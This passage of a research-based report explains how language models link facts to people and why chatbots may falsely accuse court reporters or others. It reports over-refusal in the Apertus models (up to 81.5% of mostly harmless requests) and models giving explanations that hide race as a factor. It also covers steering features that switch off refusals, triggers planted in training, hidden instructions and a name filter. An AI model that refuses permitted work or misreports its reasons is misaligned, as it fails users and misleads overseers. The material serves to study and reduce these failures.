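"Closeness" follows a bell curve that is widest for clauses in the middle of the list. On a task about musicians, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every clause as equally likely. The word-order effect showed up here too. When the answer came first in its clause, leaving the pointer out of the formula cut the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69, while leaving out the queried word hardly changed it. When the answer came last, the queried word mattered instead.

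The 95% agreement measures how well the formula predicts the model's output when researchers have made the three mechanisms disagree, not how often the model is correct. In ordinary text, the mechanisms all lead to the same answer, and the model is usually right. The other mechanisms can therefore often compensate when the model tracks position poorly in the middle of a list.

Other cues may make up for imprecise position less well in long documents. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the clauses, bringing the text to as many as about 10,000 tokens, the queried word had less influence, and position became very imprecise in the first half of the text, apart from the first clause. In a long report on twenty defendants, a model might then attribute one defendant's sentence to another listed nearby. This explains less convincingly why a model would blame the reporter,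 whose byline usually comes at the top, where position works best. But a chatbot that has searched the web may read several articles in a row, and only the first article's byline would be near the start of the combined text.

### People with several facts to their name

A real report gives more than one fact about each person. Weiss has an age, a home town, a job and a conviction, and the model must not confuse his home town with his job or with Lang's home town. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied longer passages of this kind in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin.

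They found that two models with about eight billion parameters arrange such facts roughly like a table, with a row for each person and a column for each relation, such as birthplace or current home. "Berlin" belongs in the second row and the second column. Rows and columns correspond to directions in the models' activity. When the researchers shifted the activity by one column, the original answer became less likely and the answer from the next column became more likely. Disturbing the activity along these directions lowered accuracy, while disturbing it along random directions had little or no effect.

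Relations with similar meanings also had similar positions in the table. If this holds for legal language, "was charged with" may be close to "was convicted of", and a model could more easily mistake a suspect for a convict than a reporter for one. Dai and colleagues didn't test legal terms, so this is a conjecture.

A single word may also relate to several people at once. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes models that keep separate slots for the person a text is currently describing and the previous person. Models below the frontier struggled with a task that seems to require linking one token to several people, but newer frontier models could do it. Such links are common in court reports. In "Lang testified that Weiss had forged her signature", the word "signature" relates to both Lang, whose signature it is, and Weiss, who allegedly forged it.

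Facts can also change within a text, for example when an appeal court overturns a conviction. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this, in which somebody puts objects into boxes, moves them or takes them out. The models gathered the relevant facts only once the question showed which box mattered, instead of keeping a running record of every box.

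When a pill was removed from Box 0, the models attached a "removed" tag to the pill itself instead of recording that it was no longer in that box. If there was another pill in Box 3, the model might leave that one out too. This happened in 56% of such cases with CodeLlama 13B and in 27% with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Cancelling the tag brought the missing object back in about three-quarters of these failures, which suggests that the tag caused most of them.

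In court, the equivalent of two pills would be two people charged with the same offence. Suppose a report said that a court had cleared Lang of fraud and convicted Weiss of it. If the model tagged only the word "fraud" as cleared, it could miss Weiss's conviction. This error would favour Weiss and defame no one, but it would mean that the model had attached the acquittal to the offence instead of to Lang, who has a strong interest in having it attached to her. The researchers did not test acquittals.

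### How many links a model can hold

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can read before it starts to lose track. They gave models a list that assigned a task to each of several entities, then asked for one entity's task. Their measure, *K*₅₀, is the number of pairs at which a model's recall has fallen halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. In 11 models with up to three billion parameters, it followed

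*K*₅₀ = *c* × *N*^0.82

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* is a constant. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplied its capacity by about 1.8.

In a broader but rougher test of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, size did not fully explain capacity. Capacities ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models from before 2023 and 16 for more recent ones. In one older family, Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model did hardly better than one with 410 million. Something about how developers build and train newer models seems to help, but the comparison can't show what.

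Unrelated text made the models much less accurate. With eight pairs in the list, eight of the models answered between 27% and 96% of questions correctly. When the researchers put 256 tokens of unrelated text, about the length of a short news item, between the list and the question, the same models answered only 10% to 31% correctly.

We can't predict from these results how a current commercial chatbot would handle a court report. Such chatbots are generally much larger than the models tested, and Ravulapalli and Chadha found their formula only after looking at the data. They also point out that their lists use artificial single-token answers, and that a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lost the link or failed to retrieve it.

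A summary of a trial has to get everyone's role right. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each of three roles right, its chance of getting all three right can be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how often its errors occur together. For twenty roles with the same 95% chance each, the range is from 0% to 95%.

To study where this ability comes from, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens in constantly changing pairs, so memorising pairs did not help. The networks developed tags like those that Feng and Steinhardt had found, and exchanging the tags changed the answer in 100% of cases. The figure dropped to 44% when each token appeared only as a name or only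 as an attribute during training, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens.

Varied text therefore seems to push a network to keep track of links, which it can do without when the text is repetitive. A reporter's name is repetitive in this sense, since it nearly always appears as a byline. But Li and Webb restricted every token at once, so their result doesn't show what happens when only a few names are predictable.

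### When the answer contradicts the internal record

A model may also link a fact to the right person and still give the wrong answer. To detect this, researchers need to read the link from the model's internal activity, not its output. They use probes, which are small programs trained to recognise particular information in that activity.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, designed probes that produce short logical statements. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the probes should recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They identify the people and attributes in the model's internal activity, then use the binding tags to match them. For the court report, the statement to look for would be ConvictedOf(Weiss, fraud). The researchers trained the probes on simple templates, but report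 that the probes also worked on the same facts rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish.

One test involved gender stereotypes. Dai and colleagues, who repeated it with their own method, describe a typical passage in which a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, the person living in Singapore is male, and the person living in Canada is female. The CEO is therefore a woman, but a model may follow the stereotype and answer that the CEO is the man. Feng and colleagues found that the statements their probes recovered matched the text even when the model's answers did not. The same was true when hidden instructions in the text, or a trigger planted during training, caused the model to answer incorrectly.

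Dai and colleagues' method identified the right person in 95% of passages that fitted the stereotype and 94% of those that contradicted it, which suggests that the stereotype did little to distort the link itself. The error seems to arise later, when the model uses what it has read to produce an answer. If something similar happens with court reports, a chatbot might correctly link the conviction to Weiss but still name Berger as the person convicted, because its stored associations between Berger and crime outweigh that link.

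The probes can recognise only a fixed list of relations and attributes chosen beforehand. Also, a probe that finds a link shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it, so these results are weaker evidence than those from exchanging tags.

How well a probe can identify who did what also depends on which part of the model's activity it uses. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sentences in which one person does something to another, such as a doctor treating someone. The researchers varied who acted, who came first in the sentence and how the sentence was built, so that a probe could not succeed just by picking the first name. In three recent models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a probe could identify each person's role almost perfectly from the full activity. When the probe used only a small part of the activity that is easy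 to translate into words, it did worse than when it used a random part of the same size.

Some researchers have proposed using that easily translated part to monitor what a model is about to do. On the court report, such a monitor might list "Berger", "Weiss" and "fraud" without showing who committed the fraud. It would have much the same limitation as a co-occurrence count, even though the model's full activity contained the missing information.

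### From boxes to court reports

In most of these tasks about capital cities, favourite foods and boxes, everyone has an attribute of the same kind, and the text answers every question. Questions about a criminal trial can be different. An employer might ask, "What was Berger convicted of?", when the right answer is "nothing". A model that matches twenty people to twenty foods could still fail here, because it also has to detect that the text links no conviction to Berger.

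Real reports also refer to Weiss in different ways, such as "he", "the defendant" or "the former accountant", and describe his offence in a whole sentence. Feng and Steinhardt tried one task with sentence-long descriptions, but replacing the activity at a single token no longer changed the description, because the information was spread across many tokens. Dai and colleagues looked for their table of facts in a widely used collection of real documents and found it when the passages resembled their training examples. None of these studies was designed to test court reports.

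An experiment could start with a few hundred published reports. The experimenters would give the reporter, the defendant and the witnesses invented names, so that the model could not have learned anything about them. They would also make a second version of each report with the reporter's and defendant's names swapped, in case one name sounded more criminal than the other. The model would then answer the same questions about everyone, including what each person was convicted of. The rate at which it wrongly said that reporters had been convicted would be the first direct measure of how often this kind of misreading leads to an accusation.

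The experimenters would next examine the model's internal activations when it makes these errors. If a probe showed that the model had linked the conviction to the reporter, they could swap the two people's tags and see whether the accusation moved to the defendant. If the probe showed the correct link, they would have to look for the fault in a later layer. Finally, they could put the real names back. What a model has stored about a person can override the text it is given, so if it accused reporters only under their real bylines, the cause would probably be something it had learned about those names rather than a failure to follow the report.

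## How does a model recall facts about a person, and where does recall go wrong?

If someone asks a chatbot about Maren Oldacre with web search off, the model can draw only on the question and its trained weights. Researchers have traced this kind of recall layer by layer, mostly in small models and with harmless facts about famous people and places. Their findings suggest several points at which a false accusation could arise, even if no training text accused her of anything.

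### From a name to an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 sentences for each model, all of which it completed correctly. They describe recall in three steps:

1. In the early layers, the model gathers words related to the subject at the last token of its name.
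2. The relation in question, here ownership, travels to the last token of the sentence.
3. In later layers, attention at that last token uses the relation to extract one matching attribute from the activity at the name.

The researchers examined the first step by converting the activity at the name into a ranking of words. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's top words included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. The share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J when the ranking came from the average of the name's starting embeddings. Switching off a run of early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention at the name cut it by less than 30%. Most of the related words therefore seem to come from the MLPs.

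To test the other two steps, the researchers stopped the last token from receiving information from other parts of the sentence. Blocking the name lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%. The other words mattered at earlier layers than the name did, so the researchers think information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the name. On average, the right answer ranked about 1,000th among the words at the name's position, but first in the output of the attention layer that extracted it.

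Geva and colleagues counted a word as an attribute of the subject if it appeared in those Wikipedia paragraphs, so their measure is itself a form of co-occurrence and has the same limits. The gathered words can also be wrong. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". For Oldacre, a model might gather "fraud" and "guilty" along with "newspaper", and a correct answer would then depend on which word the third step selects.

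### How weak signals add up

That selection is more complicated than the three steps suggest. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel and can draw information from different tokens. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined what individual heads contribute when the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of".

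Some attention heads attend mainly to the name and promote words associated with it, regardless of which fact is needed. One of these heads still promotes "basketball" when the sentence is about Michael Jordan's country. Other heads attend mainly to the relation and promote the names of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the last token also promote many words of the right type. Most of these signals could not produce the right answer alone. The model adds them up, and the right answer usually scores highest because they all promote it.

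The same process can also make a wrong answer the most probable. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "At the fraud trial, Maren Oldacre was the". The scores in the table are invented. To turn the totals into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

| Source of the signal | "reporter" | "defendant" | "judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
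| Her name | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| The role in question | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Her name and the role together | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Probability | 30.7% | 50.6% | 18.6% |

Her name raises the score of "reporter", the correct answer, more than that of "defendant". The question does the opposite, because accounts of trials mention defendants much more often than reporters. Her name also adds a good deal to the score of "defendant", because that word appears in so many of her articles. If the mixed heads gave "reporter" a score of 1.5 instead of 0.5, its probability would rise to about 55% and that of "defendant" would fall to 33%. This fits Tong and colleagues' finding that a strong association alone doesn't predict an error.

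Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and kept only those for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens, so they weren't studying failures. Nobody has applied this kind of analysis to a false accusation that a model actually made.

### What later studies change

Later research agrees that signals add up but complicates the three-step account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are key in GPT-style models, but finds that attention matters more in the Qwen family. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that a model can retrieve a fact from the tokens of a name in several equivalent ways. If so, a developer who disabled one path from Oldacre's name to "fraud" might leave others intact.

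Later evidence supports the second step more strongly. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers isolated the relation at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into another.

The first step is the most troubling for people who share a name. According to *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), earlier studies found that what a model gathers depends largely on the name, not on the text before it. A model that has read about two women called Maren Oldacre might therefore gather facts about both in the same place. Adding "the court reporter" after the name can't change what the model has gathered there, because the model processes the name first, but it could still affect which fact the model selects at the end.

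Context before the name may help more than that account suggests. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined questions whose answers depend on a date, such as who held an office in a given year. In four models, the year shifted the activity at the name towards the facts for that year and also influenced the last token directly. The two effects were additive, and most questions involved both. The paper therefore describes recall as a choice between competing facts. An employer who mentions Oldacre's town or newspaper might influence that choice similarly, but the study tested only dates.

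### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

A chatbot can also decline to answer, which would protect people it has little information about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for what triggers such a refusal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

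They then used sparse autoencoders to search for features that were active for one group but not the other. They scored each candidate for a "known" feature as follows:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

For "unknown" features, they reversed the subtraction. A perfect feature would score 1. They found a "known" feature and an "unknown" feature that each worked for all four types of name. The "known" feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" feature responds to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent "20 Angry Men".

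To test whether these features affect refusals, the researchers changed the features' strength in the chatbot version of the smaller model while it responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, and it even refused a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write to that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply.

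Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall. But in one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, until the feature was strengthened, and then it made up an answer. The changes were about twice the usual size of the model's activity at those layers, so they show what the features can do more clearly than how much they affect ordinary use. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

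The features also affect recall. Attention heads that extract attributes normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names, while strengthening the "known" feature increased it. So when a model treats a name as familiar, it is less likely to refuse and more likely to use whatever information it has gathered at that name.

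The information a model has stored may be false. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in Arabic, Gemma 2 2B placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the model's entity recognition features still affected its answers, even though the stored information was wrong.

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tends to decline to answer by default, but features for known names suppress this tendency. A review of the study gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact.

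A court reporter such as Oldacre could be in the same position. Hundreds of bylines might make her name familiar while teaching the model almost nothing about her except the crimes she covered. The refusal would then switch off even though most of the model's associations with her are misleading. This is still a conjecture, partly because Ferrando and colleagues discarded names for which the model got some facts right but too few to count as known, and those names would show what happens when a name is only partly familiar.

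Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case is harder to explain this way. He was a private citizen, so if ChatGPT had a similar default, it should have declined to answer when he asked about himself. His name may have resembled familiar ones closely enough to switch off the refusal. Something like this could also explain why the Tsinghua team's models refused fewer questions about strangers when surnames were more predictive, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

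### One feature for race, prison and cocaine

A model can make a stigmatising claim about a person it doesn't recognise by drawing on what it associates with a group. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for such associations in two Gemma 2 models. They ran the models on hospital discharge summaries and searched for the sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white.

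In both models, the best predictor was a feature that responded to terms such as "African-American". It also responded to pregnancy complications that are more common among Black patients, and to mentions of cocaine, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. A feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a similar pattern.

Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened the feature while the models read 500 short accounts of hospital stays. They asked the models to state each patient's race and whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers about belligerence rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. The smaller model described the patient as Black in 100% of its answers, and the larger one did so in 78%.

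None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason. In one example, the smaller model first answered "no" because nothing in the note suggested a risk. After the change, it answered "yes", citing the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A doctor who read that explanation would not learn that the change had anything to do with race, and would see another stigmatising reason instead.

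Strengthening a "white" feature barely affected the answers about belligerence (−1 and +9 points), although it did affect the race the models stated. They described the patient as white in 80% and 100% of their answers. These results aren't exactly comparable with those for Black patients, because the "white" features came from later layers. In the original layers, the researchers had found only candidates that responded to any use of the word "white", as in "white blood cell".

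### Stereotype, statistic or poorly separated feature?

The experiment may not show that the models have learned a stereotype of Black people as violent, although that is the obvious interpretation, because the feature responds to violence and prison as well as race. Strengthening it may have added a suggestion of violence directly, instead of making the patient Black and leaving the model to infer violence from that. Ahsan and Wallace describe the experiment as changing only the patient's race, which seems too strong.

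The feature may also reflect a real statistical link in the hospital's records. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, so a feature that responded only to racial terms would have been a poor predictor. Yet for a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one white patient, the feature is stronger for the Black patient about 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one, compared with 50% by chance. Other words it responds to must have been more common in Black patients' summaries. Some of those words describe pregnancy complications, and others may reflect whom the police arrest or what hospital staff choose to write down. All the summaries came from one hospital system in Boston, so the link might differ elsewhere.

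A third possibility is that the autoencoder combined concepts that the model represents separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and that autoencoders are meant to separate these concepts. Levinson's example of baked and web-tracking cookies shows that they can fail to do so. Autoencoders are also trained to use few features at a time, which favors merging concepts that often appear together.

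Accidental mixing alone probably doesn't explain the extra concepts, because they are not a random assortment and they recur across three models. Co-occurrence in training text could have led the model to associate these concepts and the autoencoder to merge them into one feature. To tell these two effects apart, researchers could train an autoencoder that has one feature for Black identity and another for incarceration, then strengthen each alone. If strengthening the Black identity feature still made the model predict belligerence, that would be much better evidence of a stereotype.

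Ahsan and Wallace also tested the models without relying on the feature, by changing only the race stated in a patient's note. When the smaller model was asked whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, "African-American" raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 0.15. If a white patient had an even chance of a "yes", a Black patient with an otherwise identical note would have about a 54% chance. For uterine fibroids in the larger model, the gap was 0.51, which would raise an even chance to about 62%. Stated race therefore affected the answers, though far less than strengthening the feature did.

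Switching off the feature worked well only in a simple task. When the smaller model wrote 500 fictional descriptions of patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. With the feature off, the share fell to 46%. In the more realistic tasks, the researchers switched off all seven or nine features they had found for race and ethnicity. This reduced the racial gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and had no effect in the other three tests. The researchers suggest that in complex notes, the model spreads information about race across many features and mixes it with medical concepts. A feature can therefore reveal an association without being the main way race affects a decision.

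### When memory overrides the text

Stored knowledge can also interfere when a model is working from a supplied text. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting errors in 1,000 Wikipedia passages and asking eight models to summarise or rephrase them. If a student's essay calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War, a summary should report that. A model that changes "American" to "Chinese" states a true fact but misrepresents the essay, and a teacher who reads only the summary won't see the student's mistake. The researchers call this kind of correction "harmful factuality hallucination".

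The researchers replaced names and other specific terms in two ways. One method added random noise to a term's embedding and chose the word nearest the result, which might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". The other asked a language model for a plausible substitute of the same type. The researchers then checked whether each output contained the replacement, the original, both or neither.

The next table shows results for summaries with the first method. The first two columns give percentages of all planted errors. The last column covers only cases where just one of the two terms appeared, and gives the share in which the original was restored.

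| Model | Original restored | Planted error kept | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 10.01% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88% | 10.57% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 10.66% | 33% |
| o1 | 3.88% | 11.03% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.78% | 17.95% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81% | 11.42% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.84% | 17.51% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.88% | 29.70% | 6% |

The rates in the first column look low mainly because most summaries left out both terms. When a summary included one of them, GPT-4o restored the original term about a third of the time. With the second method, the share was lower, 5% to 15%, perhaps because the substitutes fitted the passages better.

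Li and colleagues conclude that larger models more often override a text with memorized information. Larger models generally memorize more, so they have more information that can override a text. The three Llama models support the conclusion, as does the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, had the highest rate of all, so size evidently isn't the only influence.

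The researchers also report that GPT-4o restored far more terms from the first quarter of a passage (11.81%) than from the last quarter (0.97%). Much of this difference arises because summaries seldom mention anything from the end. Among cases where only one of the two terms appeared, GPT-4o restored 43% in the first quarter and 21% in the last, so the effect of position is closer to twofold than twelvefold.

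In this study, the models had stored correct facts and were given texts that contradicted them. A model could make a false accusation in the reverse case, if it were given an accurate article about Oldacre and replaced her role with a false one it had stored. Li and colleagues did not test false stored facts, and most of the terms they changed came from Wikipedia articles on subjects that probably appeared often in the models' training data. A model may have less stored information about a private person with which to override an article.

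People whose legal situation has changed may be at greater risk. Suppose hundreds of articles in a model's training data reported a man's conviction, and an appeal court later overturned it. The model might find the one article about his acquittal through web search and still describe him as a convicted criminal. Unlike the models that corrected Confucius's nationality, it would replace a true statement with an outdated one.

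## What reduces false and stigmatising claims, and what does not?

A man whose conviction was overturned on appeal would want chatbots to stop calling him a criminal. A chatbot's developer could train it to decline questions about him, block it from printing his name, or make it check its answers against reports of his acquittal. Engineers could also try to change the model's internal representations. Researchers have measured this last approach most precisely, but they developed it to reduce bias against groups, and it probably could not help one man.

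### Removing a direction

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the gender bias of a word by how far its embedding lay along the direction from "she" to "he":

bias of "nurse" = nurse · (he − she)

They then set this value to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". Two years later, Zhao and colleagues changed how GloVe is trained so that most information about gender would end up in the last number of each word's list. Users could then drop that number.

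Both methods worked by this measure, but *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) pointed out that "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Most pairs of words remained about as similar as before, so words with the same stereotype stayed close together. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half biased towards male and half towards female, and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict which gender a word leaned towards, and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time in either test.

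| Method | Sorting, original embedding | Sorting, after debiasing | Classifier, original embedding | Classifier, after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the direction to zero | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Dropping the last number | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

These are the most stereotyped words in the vocabulary, and the gender associated with less stereotyped words may be harder to recover. Still, a program that screens CVs could learn to favour words typical of men's CVs without using "he" or "she". A developer who moved "Oldacre" away from "fraud" in an embedding would face the same problem, because the name might still be close to "embezzled", "defendant" and "sentenced".

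Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied a similar idea inside language models and measured its effect on decisions. They averaged a model's activity over texts about White people and over texts about Black people, and took the difference as a direction for race. They did the same for gender. Apart from a rescaling step, the correction at every layer and every token was

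new activity = old activity − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose the average position is 4 for one group and −2 for the other, so the midpoint is 1. Applicants at 4 and −2 both move to 1, so that direction no longer distinguishes them, while the rest of the model's activity stays the same. Setting the position to zero instead, as in the 2016 method, left some models unable to give valid answers.

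All the prompts in their hiring tests told the model not to discriminate. In simple tests, this kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. But when the researchers added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, the gap between Black and White candidates in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, but they returned when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

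The internal correction was much more reliable. In the four open models whose internal activity the researchers could edit, it cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by 0.10 points for Mistral, 0.48 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma 3 12B.

Removing names from CVs may not prevent bias, because Karvonen and Marks found that models also responded to an alumni club at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges. The correction reduced this bias too, even though its directions came from a separate set of invented texts. Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

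All these gaps favoured Black and female candidates. The experiment shows that the correction can make decisions more equal, but Karvonen and Marks didn't test whether a corrected model stops linking Black patients to cocaine or prison. Nor did they test whether race could still be recovered from the corrected activity, which Gonen and Goldberg would have checked. Karvonen and Marks say they aimed to change decisions, not to erase every association. That may be enough for an applicant, but a company would have to test each new use of the model separately.

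This method probably would not stop a model from falsely attributing crimes to Maren Oldacre. A direction for race comes from many texts about two groups, but a direction for "Oldacre" would have to come from comparing texts that include her name with texts that don't, and the difference would include her job and her newspaper as well as the crimes. Removing that direction might erase what the model has learned about her. Removing a direction for crime would leave the model unable to describe the trials she covered. Neither change would help if the model had misread an article, since it could still attribute Peter Lund's conviction to the person named at the top.

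### Declining to answer

Chatbots have little true information about most private people, so users lose almost nothing when a chatbot answers "I don't know" to a question about one of them. If ChatGPT had declined to answer Arve Hjalmar Holmen's question about himself, it would not have falsely claimed that he had committed two murders.

Current models differ enormously in how often they decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis puts factual questions on many topics to them and calculates

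guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined or left incomplete)

The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Published | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
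| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The rate is the share of wrong guesses among only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the other 42%, which is about 5% of all questions. Argon answers 48% correctly and about 2% wrongly. Carbon therefore gives ten percentage points more correct answers than Argon and between two and three points more wrong ones. Many users would accept that trade-off, but someone named in one of the extra wrong answers might not.

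OpenAI's Astra guessed more often in November than its predecessor had in October, so newer models don't necessarily guess less. These figures don't measure how often models falsely accuse people, because the questions are not specifically about people.

A more relevant test accompanied the October 2026 release of Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers asked the models about real private individuals. They looked for answers that identified a person correctly but got their biography wrong, and used a two-step prompt to see whether the models would treat a fictitious lawsuit as real.

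The models refused in the vast majority of cases. When they did answer, they added a disclaimer or wrote something that nobody could reasonably connect with the real person. They also rejected the invented lawsuit almost every time in English, German, French and Italian, but not in Serbian, which the testers included because it has less training text. In the same tests, the models warned users about harmful health advice in every language except Serbian. So a refusal that protects someone when the question is in German may fail when it is in Serbian.

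The testers did this by hand and gave no count of names or refusals, so the result is encouraging but imprecise. Xu and colleagues do give figures for related tests, in percentages:

| Test | 8B, version 1.0 | 8B, version 1.5 | 70B, version 1.0 | 70B, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to describe something invented | 27.0 | 87.1 | 61.5 | 87.9 |
| Declined a short question about something real | 9.4 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
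| Answered a short question about something real wrongly | 71.9 | 71.5 | 54.0 | 59.6 |

The new models are much better at recognising that a thing doesn't exist, but they guess about real things as much as before. This is a problem for a court reporter, who is real and whose name appears hundreds of times in the training data. The result is also consistent with the Tsinghua experiment, in which refusal training worked less well as the link between surnames and attributes grew stronger.

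Models can also start refusing requests they should answer. On a set of difficult but mostly harmless requests, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% after its first stage of instruction training and 81.5% by its release. The larger model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. A model may rightly refuse some of these requests, so Xu and colleagues report the trend and don't treat the final figures as error rates. The later training changed many things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from efforts to protect private people.

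A model that declines to answer when it learned nothing about a person in training may still make a false accusation after a web search. If it misreads Oldacre's article about Lund, it has what looks like a sourced answer and no reason to decline. An employer's screening tool that scores every applicant can't decline unless someone builds in that option.

### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped working when they mentioned David Mayer. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. In a blog post, the programmer Willison (2024) notes that many of these people had complained that ChatGPT defamed them.

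According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the cause was a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output before it reached the user. 404 Media found that a blocked name anywhere in a prompt could end the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards could also end it. The filter applied only to ChatGPT's consumer apps and, as Willison points out, did not affect developers who used OpenAI's models in their own products. The filter had therefore not removed anything the models had learned.

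This kind of filter blocks every sentence that contains the name, including true ones about that person and about everyone else who shares it. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Blocks Certain Names, Raising Concerns Over AI Content Filters* mentions that this could cause trouble for teachers. A teacher who pastes in a class list that includes a David Mayer, for instance, might get an error. Nobody could tell which David Mayer the filter was for. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ZME Science reports that the name worked again within a day, while the other names stayed blocked.

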